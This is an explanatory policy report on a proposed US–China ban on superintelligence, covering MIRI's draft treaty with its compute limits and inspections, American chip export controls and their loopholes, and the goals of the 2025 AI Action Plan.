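# American AI dominance policy and China's willingness to accept a ban on superintelligence

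## What would a ban on superintelligence ask of the United States and China?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far surpasses humans at essentially all mental tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but many AI companies have made it their stated goal, and some researchers expect that people would lose control of it and that everyone could die as a result. They propose an international ban, which supporters also call a halt, on developing superintelligence until developers can do it safely. The ban would need both the United States and China because most leading AI development happens there.

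The American government restricts China's access to advanced AI chips and talks about winning an AI race. People disagree about whether this policy makes China less likely to accept a ban, and about whether China would join one if the United States did not visibly restrain itself first. As of early December 2026, no government had offered such a ban to another, so any answer has to rest on indirect evidence.

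Since 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI of every kind, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) explains. When American officials announce talks with China on SI, they mean talks on AI in general, not specifically on superintelligence.

### Why a ban would count chips

Engineers train a modern AI system instead of programming its behaviour by hand. In a training run, an automated process adjusts the numbers in a network, step by step, until the system does well on huge quantities of data. The network can hold trillions of these numbers, so training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP (each is roughly one addition or multiplication). The computing power used to train and run AI systems is called compute. Better algorithms also improve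 AI, but in recent years most of the advance has come from using more compute.

Ideally a ban would limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training a system. A developer can, however, estimate the compute in advance. Anyone can copy software in seconds, but the compute to train a leading system comes from thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which very few firms can make. The American company NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

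Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think a data centre with 100,000 top-end chips is easy to find from its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They also note that China has a growing chip industry, so watching NVIDIA and TSMC would not be enough.

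### The draft agreement

Scher and his three co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Their report contains the most detailed proposal for a ban so far, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Drafts of a limit on compute date to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The MIRI draft borrows from the same treaties and from the American-Soviet arms control agreements.

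Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a figure they say many experts accept, would justify a halt, so their case does not require readers to be as alarmed as they are. A reader or government that puts the risk far lower has much less reason to accept the burdens described below.

The core of the draft is a set of limits on training.

| Amount of training | Rule in the MIRI draft |
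|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports code and data beforehand, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing system | Banned |

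Under the draft, companies in both countries would have to train new models at a smaller scale than they already use, although they could keep running the models they have. The upper limit is 10^24 FLOP, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about three times that amount. By mid-2025, developers around the world had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. About 30 had passed 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

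A limit on training works only if nobody has a large hidden stock of chips. The draft therefore also sets a hardware threshold. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Scher and colleagues chose the number to fit the training limits. By their calculation, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Hobbyists and small laboratories could do small-scale work without telling anyone, while anyone trying to break the training limits with an undeclared cluster of that size would find it impractically slow. Each member would have 120 days to find and declare its clusters, and would update the list every 90 days.

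The draft also forbids or supervises some research, which is its most unusual demand. It would restrict work on more efficient training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips and ways to manufacture them. It does so because better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of about three each year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, an unmonitored training run of 10^22 FLOP would match a banned run of 10^24 FLOP after a little over four years. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post on the blog of MIRI's technical governance team, raises the possibility of a rate that would close the same gap in about 14 months. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors inside organisations that used to do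 such work.

The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and the council would act only by consensus. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body that runs inspections. These rules would give each power a great deal of protection against the other. But because a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site requires the council's consensus, either power could block one on its own soil under the current draft. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers and leaving both powers free to use their own intelligence services.

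Enforcement begins with sanctions and visa bans. If those fail, members may sabotage or bomb facilities developing superintelligence, even in countries that have not joined. A member may leave with 12 months' notice, but during that year it must give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable.

### What each side would give up

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the deal "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", gives up useful AI capabilities, risks leaking sensitive information through inspections, and would hurt industry and financial markets. They accept that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, though they consider an unchecked race more dangerous in that respect. The United States would probably keep its lead at first, since its existing systems would stay in service, but it could no longer stay ahead by training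 larger systems than anyone else.

The draft mostly lists the burdens on the United States, but China would also have to reveal where its AI chips are, let American inspectors into its data centres and accept an American veto over monitored training runs. It would have to accept limits on chip research while its chip industry is still trying to catch up, which could leave it dependent on foreign suppliers for as long as the ban lasted. In return, it could buy AI chips from other members with a presumption of approval, though chip-making equipment would still need American consent. It would also no longer face a rival racing towards superintelligence. Beijing claims Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, as its own territory, so the draft suggests that Taiwan accept inspections without becoming a member, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

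Estimates by Scher and colleagues suggest that an American pause without China would achieve little. If the United States stopped alone, they think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. They base these figures on a 2025 ranking of AI models, so the figures reflect the American lead at that time, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how far the frontier was from superintelligence. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher also argued against racing ahead of China, because it gains only a couple of months. A lead this short weakens the case for a unilateral pause, and it would also give the leader little time to make its systems safe.

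The largest concession is political. Scher and colleagues write that as of mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They predict that leaders who understood the danger would act, but offer no direct evidence from either government. MIRI later added that political will often looks absent until it suddenly appears, for example after a crisis or a near miss.

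If both governments wait for that moment, a ban they could have checked in 2025 may be harder to check. The limits cover training, but developers increasingly improve results by using more compute when a finished system works on a problem. Scher and colleagues judged that the systems of August 2025 were probably not capable enough for such use to speed up AI research substantially, but warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, as systems improved.

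### From declarations to limits

Because the political will is missing, the report by Scher and colleagues includes a path that starts with small steps. They call it hypothetical and do not recommend it as the only route.

The process would begin with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Each country would start tracking its own chips, and both would fund research on how each side could verify that the other is keeping an agreement. They would next set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential information each year about the most powerful systems and the data centres behind them, and give advance notice of very large training runs. The two governments would take all these steps before negotiating the ban on large runs and testing ways to check how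 chips are used. The full agreement would follow, other countries would join, and researchers would use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.

Actual diplomacy in 2026 resembles some of the early steps in MIRI's path. In September the two governments agreed to hold an AI dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither measure restrains AI development or includes any means of verification, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), an essay in the American defence-policy magazine War on the Rocks. MIRI's path begins with steps that require little sacrifice, so progress on them is weak evidence that either government would accept the later limits.

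### Three claims about American policy

A ban would require Washington to give up a lead that its policy exists to protect. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the United States limits China's access to high-end chips to keep its advantage, although it licenses some sales. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing would have to open its data centres to a rival that says it intends to win, and to believe that this rival was keeping its own promises. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips.

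The conclusion that American policy is what prevents a ban on superintelligence combines several claims that need different evidence.

American dominance policy consists of measures and statements whose declared aim is to lead the world in AI and stay ahead of China. The mildest claim about its effect is that it makes China less willing to agree to a ban on superintelligence. This could be true whether China is still willing or would have refused anyway. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the effect has been overwhelming, since it collects Chinese statements in favour of global AI rules from 2017 onwards, including a 2026 speech in which President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control". But a government can favour global AI rules and still reject a ban. Some American strategists think a wider American lead would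 instead make China more willing to agree.

Dominance policy is probably not the only thing preventing agreement, so a ban might not follow if Washington dropped it. MIRI concedes that the Chinese government is not very worried about superintelligence, and such a government has little reason to accept foreign inspectors, whatever Washington does. China also has its own ambitions, and its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. American policy can also block a ban without affecting Chinese opinion, because the United States would have to sign it too. Trump said in November 2026 that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. One member of Congress, the Democrat Yassamin Ansari, called for a ban on superintelligence in the same month, but that is far from an American offer. If the main obstacle is in Washington,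 we learn little about how to remove it from evidence of resentment in Beijing.

Even if dominance policy is the only obstacle to a ban, it does not follow that the United States must adopt or publicly offer some restraint before China commits itself. Washington could abandon the policy in the same treaty in which China accepts its own limits. The MIRI draft works that way, with both countries declaring their chips by the same deadline. The argument for a first move also assumes that Beijing would not believe an American offer until Washington had given something up. On the 2025 estimate, an American halt to training would use up the lead in about six months if China carried on. A public offer to negotiate would sacrifice far less, but for that reason Beijing might not find it convincing.

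## How do American chip controls on China work, and what have they done?

An American pause would use up a lead that rests partly on chips, and since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best ones out of China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of sensitive goods, and anyone who wants to send one to a restricted country or customer must apply for a licence. Under a "presumption of denial", Commerce refuses almost all applications, while under case-by-case review it can approve as many as it likes. Washington can therefore open or close the trade in a particular chip without changing the list.

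### What the rules cover

The Commerce Department decides which chips need an export licence mainly by a score called total processing performance, or TPP. The score is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. NVIDIA's H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000.

The October 2022 rule covered chips that scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at high speed. NVIDIA responded by making versions of its best chips with slower connections for China. A year later, the Commerce Department dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area, so that sellers could not get around the rule by linking several smaller chips. NVIDIA then designed the H20, which scored just under 2,400 and so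 stayed below the new threshold.

Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, where American law does not normally apply. The foreign direct product rule extends American law to goods made abroad with American technology, software or machinery. Since advanced chip factories everywhere depend on some American tools, the rule lets Washington bar a Taiwanese factory from making an advanced chip for a Chinese customer.

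The 2023 rules restrict China's ability to manufacture advanced chips as well as buy them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, because controls on finished chips would matter less if China could make equally good ones. In December 2024, Commerce added high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, to the controls. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the same rule also covered more chipmaking equipment and software and brought more goods made outside the United States under American jurisdiction.

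Commerce also keeps an Entity List of firms that need a licence for goods other buyers can get without one. It added 140 names in December 2024 (*Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, 2024). Listing a firm does not always cover its affiliates. Commerce listed Inspur, a Chinese server maker, in March 2023, but left out its American affiliate Aivres, which kept buying from NVIDIA. Between December 2024 and the end of 2025, a Malaysian company imported goods from Aivres with a declared value of $4.6 billion, and people familiar with the trade said many of the chips went on to China. *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026) relays these findings from a Financial Times investigation.

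### Four years of changes

| Date | American measure | China's access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and the machines that make them | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Lower thresholds; licences for Chinese-headquartered firms wherever they operate | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Memory chips, more chipmaking equipment, 140 more listed firms | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: licences for advanced chips worldwide | Tighter on paper; never enforced |
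| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announcement that Commerce will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Promise of licences for the H20 | Looser |
| December 2025 | Decision to allow H200 sales for a 25 per cent share | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms | Tighter |

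The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days in office. The rule sorted countries into tiers and required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, to stop China getting them through third countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before it was due to take effect, and did not replace it for eighteen months. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* links this gap to the growth of data centres in places such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent the chips they were not allowed to buy.

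In April 2025 the administration began requiring licences for the H20, which stopped sales, but in July it promised to grant them. The H20 was a weak chip for training, although its fast memory made it useful for running finished models.

The H200 decision in December 2025 went much further. The H200 does about as many operations a second as the H100, so it scores nearly seven times as high as the H20 and more than three times the 2022 threshold. It stayed on the control list, but a January 2026 Commerce rule replaced the presumption of denial for license applications with case-by-case review and added security conditions. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

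### What Washington approved and what China received

For almost a year nobody outside government knew how many H200s Commerce had approved. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the export control law to publish the licence data. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and Commerce had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

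The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered the H200 and a comparable chip from AMD. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports these figures and explains why they are a poor guide to how many chips China received. In May about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200, but no chips had arrived. In July Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

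Both governments seem to have slowed the trade. American conditions complicated shipments, and Beijing was reportedly hesitant to let its firms buy, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). NVIDIA later said it had stopped selling H200s to China altogether, though in the three months to October 2026 it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region. The licence data is good evidence of what the Trump administration was willing to sell, but a poor measure of Chinese computing power.

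### Renting chips in other countries

Before November 2026, sellers needed a licence to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated (Legal 500, *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026). They could ship the same chips to a locally owned data centre in Malaysia or Singapore without a licence.

Chinese firms could rent time on advanced AI chips installed in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of these chips, out of proportion to the size of their economies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The fund manager Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP that a chip could sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

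The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November and in force from 19 November, is the Trump administration's attempt to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Its main provision requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Commerce Department reviews applications case by case.

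A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP, counted across linked sites. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which takes the figure from TechCrunch. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assumed for H100s, 750 of them would reach the draft ban's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two weeks. So without anyone seeking a licence, a Chinese company can still rent enough computing power to train a model that the ban would prohibit. It could not rent enough to match the largest American training runs, which is what the rule is meant to prevent.

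The rule also reaches chips that suppliers have already delivered. If a foreign data centre later starts selling a significant volume of computing to Chinese firms, its owner or operator must get permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres that were already doing so have 90 days from the start of the rule, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers must ask data centres who their customers are and who owns those customers. If a centre refuses to answer, Commerce presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what online shops and social media show their users, are exempt.

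To curb smuggling, a separate provision requires a licence for any advanced chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with their headquarters or parent in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. Commerce can add countries to the list, and it threatens import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion. Another provision covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for dealings between approved parties, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

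The remaining provisions tighten the checks on factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers and formally repeal the Diffusion Rule, which no one had ever enforced.

### Disagreement inside the American government

The November rule does not seem to come from a settled strategy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

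The legal basis is disputed too. Commerce earlier advised companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user, and asked Congress for a law to cover the practice. It now maintains that its October 2023 rule already forbade sending chips abroad "for an entity" in China, even when that entity only rented them. If that reading holds, many data centres in Southeast Asia were breaking American law for years while their owners believed they were complying.

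Domestic politics explains much of the rule's timing. In late October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company and large NVIDIA customer, of working for Chinese intelligence. Investigators had spent two years examining whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang briefly lost his job as NVIDIA's chief executive over the affair, and that it led to demands from both parties for stricter controls. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress and were promising investigations. A Chinese official could still reasonably see the rule as part of a long-term plan to hold China back.

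### What has changed since 16 November

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries to the Entity List the week after the rule came out. On 29 November Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that Washington would tighten the controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

The larger change is under way in Congress, where lawmakers have been trying since July to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the move (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December the lawmakers won the last committee chairman's approval they needed. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, writes that this greatly increases the odds that the bills become law, because Congress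 has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. A year earlier, NVIDIA got a similar measure removed with White House support.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell and comparable chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. The Commerce Department already refuses such sales, so the bill would mainly prevent the president from allowing them during that period. The Match Act would restrict chipmaking equipment, including machines from ASML.

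The Chip Security Act is meant to track chips after they leave the United States. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require that every covered chip exported have some means of showing whether it has gone somewhere forbidden, such as location checks using timed signals or regular on-site audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that owners can move chips before an audit they know is coming, and that nuclear inspectors use short notice for this reason. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound if Commerce chooses audits and announces them in advance.

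Some of these measures would be useful for a ban. Scher and colleagues would have each country find and declare its large clusters, which is easier if chips can report their location and data centre operators check who their customers are. But the American rules only track chips that leave the United States. Washington would learn a great deal about Chinese computing power without Beijing learning anything about American computing power, so China has no reason to see the rules as a first step towards a joint system.

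### Controls on models

A country that lacks chips can still gain from American AI if its companies can use the models that American firms train. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. The November 2026 rule removed that control along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule.

Washington and American companies have other ways to limit access. In June 2026, a suspension cut off foreign nationals, including citizens of friendly countries, from some of the American company Anthropic's models. The chip rules, by contrast, depend on where a company has its headquarters, not on a person's nationality.

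American officials accuse Chinese laboratories of copying models by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. Distillation requires no access to the stronger model's weights and far less computing power than the original training, so chip controls do little to prevent it. It also matters for estimates of what the controls achieve, because if Chinese models owe part of their quality to American ones, they could fall further behind once American companies learn to block the practice.

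### How large the gap is

Estimates of the gap between the two countries' models range from about three months to about eight, partly because they measure different things.

Chris McGuire, a former American official who wants strict controls, puts the lag in Chinese models' capabilities at about eight months. He also estimates that the AI chips China produces amount to about 2 per cent of American firms' AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by about three months on average. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute put that gap at four to eight months. These two estimates cover open models from all countries, but they are a rough guide to China's position because Chinese companies make many of the strongest ones. Both are a year old and rely on standard tests, on which developers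 can improve their scores by preparing. The six months that Scher and colleagues assumed is in the middle of these estimates.

McGuire's 2 per cent estimate covers only chips that China makes itself. Chinese laboratories also train on foreign chips, which partly explains how China could be only eight months behind. The analyst Lian Jye Su told AFP that Chinese developers were "still using cutting-edge Nvidia chips to train their models". Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in the summer of 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

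China also gets some chips through smuggling. The American Justice Department has brought roughly six cases, and in one it charged employees of the server maker Super Micro with illegally sending $510 million worth of servers to China. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* describes dummy servers set up to fool American inspectors and a hairdryer used to remove serial numbers. When a news report claimed in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built a model with thousands of smuggled chips, NVIDIA called this far-fetched. A year later, Huang told the Senate he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA chips.

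Court cases show only the smuggling that prosecutors found, so nobody knows how many chips got through, which makes it hard to work out what the controls have achieved. China's eight-month lag could mean that they work badly, since China is close behind despite them, or that they work well, if China would otherwise have caught up. There is no comparison case to settle the matter. The November rule may provide something like a test, since it closes the largest legal route around the older rules. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a CNBC report that tighter access to NVIDIA chips and limits on distillation could widen the gap through 2027. If the gap stayed the same size, that would be evidence that the controls matter less than both governments seem to think.

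### Did the controls speed up China's own chips?

Huang argued for years that the restrictions were creating NVIDIA's future competitors. He had a commercial interest in that argument, but events give it some support. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, announced in September 2026 that its next generation would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips. Chinese chips are weaker, so buyers use more of them. This costs more and uses more electricity, but the state subsidises the chips and power is cheap. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports all of this and quotes the analyst Poe Zhao's view that NVIDIA chips "are no longer the only path".

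Supporters of the controls can reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014. The controls added a guaranteed market, since Chinese companies that would have preferred NVIDIA now had to buy Chinese chips. But the controls also made those chips harder to produce, by keeping the best machines and memory out of China.

Events after the H200 decision don't fit Huang's argument well. If a shortage of American chips drove the Chinese effort, renewed sales should have slowed it. Instead, Beijing hesitated to buy, and Huawei sped up its schedule. The H200 offer may have been too small and uncertain to have any effect, but it seems more likely that Chinese leaders had already decided not to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. In that case, selling chips now would not undo the damage from 2022.

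Chinese companies still want American chips. The licence applications cover 3.4 million of them, and smuggled chips sell in China for several times their normal price. The controls seem to have left Chinese companies with less computing power for now and strengthened Beijing's determination to replace American suppliers. How soon it can do so is uncertain, though McGuire estimates that it has a very long way to go. Progress towards replacing them would also make a ban harder to check, since other governments cannot trace Chinese-made chips through NVIDIA and TSMC.

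### The record as Beijing sees it

The controls look unstable from Beijing. Washington banned the H20, then allowed it again within months. It refused the H200 for two years, then offered to allow sales for a share of the revenue, and Congress may now take that decision away from the president. The November 2026 rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. A Chinese negotiator promised chips in return for some restraint would have to ask whether the promise would last a year.

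American chip controls have loosened in some ways and tightened in others. The Trump administration raised the level of chip it was willing to sell, from the H20 to one nearly seven times as fast. But neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has let China buy the newest generation since 2022, and the rules have steadily expanded from shipments to China to Chinese companies abroad, and then to anyone's use of a chip on their behalf. The loosening has come mostly through decisions that an official could quickly reverse, and few chips have reached China because of it. The bills now before Congress would be harder to undo. A president can suspend a Commerce rule as part of a deal with Beijing, but would generally need Congress to agree to lift a ban written into law.

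## What does Washington mean by winning the AI race?

American officials stated the aim behind the chip controls weeks before the October 2022 rule came out. On 16 September, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a technology summit that the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He argued that it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced processors and memory chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022).

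Under the older approach, which Sullivan called a sliding scale, Washington could let China buy more advanced chips as American ones improved. A government that wants the largest possible lead has no such reason to loosen controls, because any Chinese progress shrinks the lead. Sullivan also said sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and he concluded that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time. He said the United States had to lead in several technologies, including AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and clean energy. He did not mention superintelligence or say how large a lead would be enough.

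### From dominance to a race

*Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order Trump signed on 23 January 2025, makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order does not define dominance or mention China or a race. It required officials to find and undo any actions taken under Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI that got in the way of the new policy, and it gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write a plan.

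The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) in July under the heading "Winning the Race". Michael Kratsios, Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and acting national security adviser, signed the introduction. They argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and they compare the contest to the space race. Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" in the White House (2025) press release and said the world should continue "to run on American technology".

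The first of the plan's three pillars is innovation. The administration wants the United States to have "the most powerful AI systems in the world", and it expects private companies to build them if the government removes obstacles. It would repeal federal rules that slow AI down and steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. It would also encourage companies to release open models, hoping that American models become the standard for businesses and researchers abroad. Chinese companies could use those models too, so here the administration puts worldwide use of American technology ahead of keeping it from China.

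Much of the pillar is about using AI rather than inventing it. The administration thinks the main obstacle to benefiting from AI is that large organisations, such as hospitals, are slow to adopt it. It wants the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively" and to regularly compare their progress with that of rival militaries. In a national emergency, the Pentagon would get priority access to commercial computing power.

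The second pillar is infrastructure, above all electricity. According to the plan, American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. The administration would speed up permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants, open federal land to them, and build the country's AI computing on American products. This construction gives more companies something to lose from a ban, since a limit on training would remove one of the main uses for the largest data centres.

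### The international pillar

The third pillar matters most for a ban because its seven items set out how the United States intends to deal with other governments.

The first is to sell American AI to allies. The United States would offer chips, models, software, applications and standards as a package to every country willing to join an American-led alliance. The Commerce Department would collect proposals from groups of companies, and other agencies would help arrange the deals. The administration reasons that countries that cannot buy from America will buy from its rivals. Washington has since begun to build such an alliance. On 15 November 2026 it signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains with nine partner countries, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and Israel, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations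 at APEC Meeting*.

The second item is to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The plan names the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and several organisations that set technical standards. It says that too many of their efforts on AI have favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. American diplomats are to stay in these bodies and argue for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* suggests that regulation bothers the administration more than China does. If so, Washington might resist international limits on AI even if Beijing had no part in writing them.

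Three more items concern export controls. The Commerce Department would explore checking the location of advanced chips, a step Congress may now require, and would work with intelligence agencies to find out where smugglers are diverting them. It would extend the controls from complete chipmaking machines to their components. Allies would have to adopt similar controls and not sell China what American firms cannot, and Washington would use tariffs and the foreign direct product rule against any that refused. The plan also recommends agreements among groups of allies so that the controls do not depend on "multilateral treaty bodies" alone.

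These items conflict with the first one, because chips that American companies sell abroad can end up serving Chinese customers. The exemption for American companies in the November 2026 chip rule eases the conflict by protecting both American sales and the controls. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* observes that the plan mostly describes partner countries as potential customers or as obstacles to be brought into line.

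The last two items are about danger. Government experts would test the most powerful models, American and foreign, for risks such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The administration expects adversaries to soon have models with the same dangers as American ones. To stop people from making pathogens with AI's help, it would require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and it would work with allies to spread the practice. This is the closest the plan comes to an international safety rule, and the plan proposes no talks or agreements with China.

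### What the plan leaves out

The plan never mentions superintelligence, artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) or the possibility of humans losing control of AI. The signatories promise to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks", but the specific dangers they discuss are theft, misuse by hostile governments and criminals, and unreliable systems.

In a passage that comes closer, the White House acknowledges that experts poorly understand the inner workings of the most advanced systems and often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It recommends a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency, to make models easier to interpret and control. People who fear losing control of AI want the same research, but the White House recommends it because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.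 A government that held this view would fund safety research but have no reason to stop training larger models in the meantime.

### Three things dominance could mean

American officials could mean at least three things by dominance, and a ban would affect each of them differently.

| Meaning | Support in the order and the plan | Effect of a ban like MIRI's |
|---|---|---|
| Market share: other countries buy and build on American AI | Strong | The market would grow more slowly, but American firms could keep selling their existing systems |
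| Military advantage: American forces have better AI than their rivals | Strong | Both sides would keep what they have, and neither could train much stronger systems |
| Being first to superintelligence | None stated | Nobody could try |

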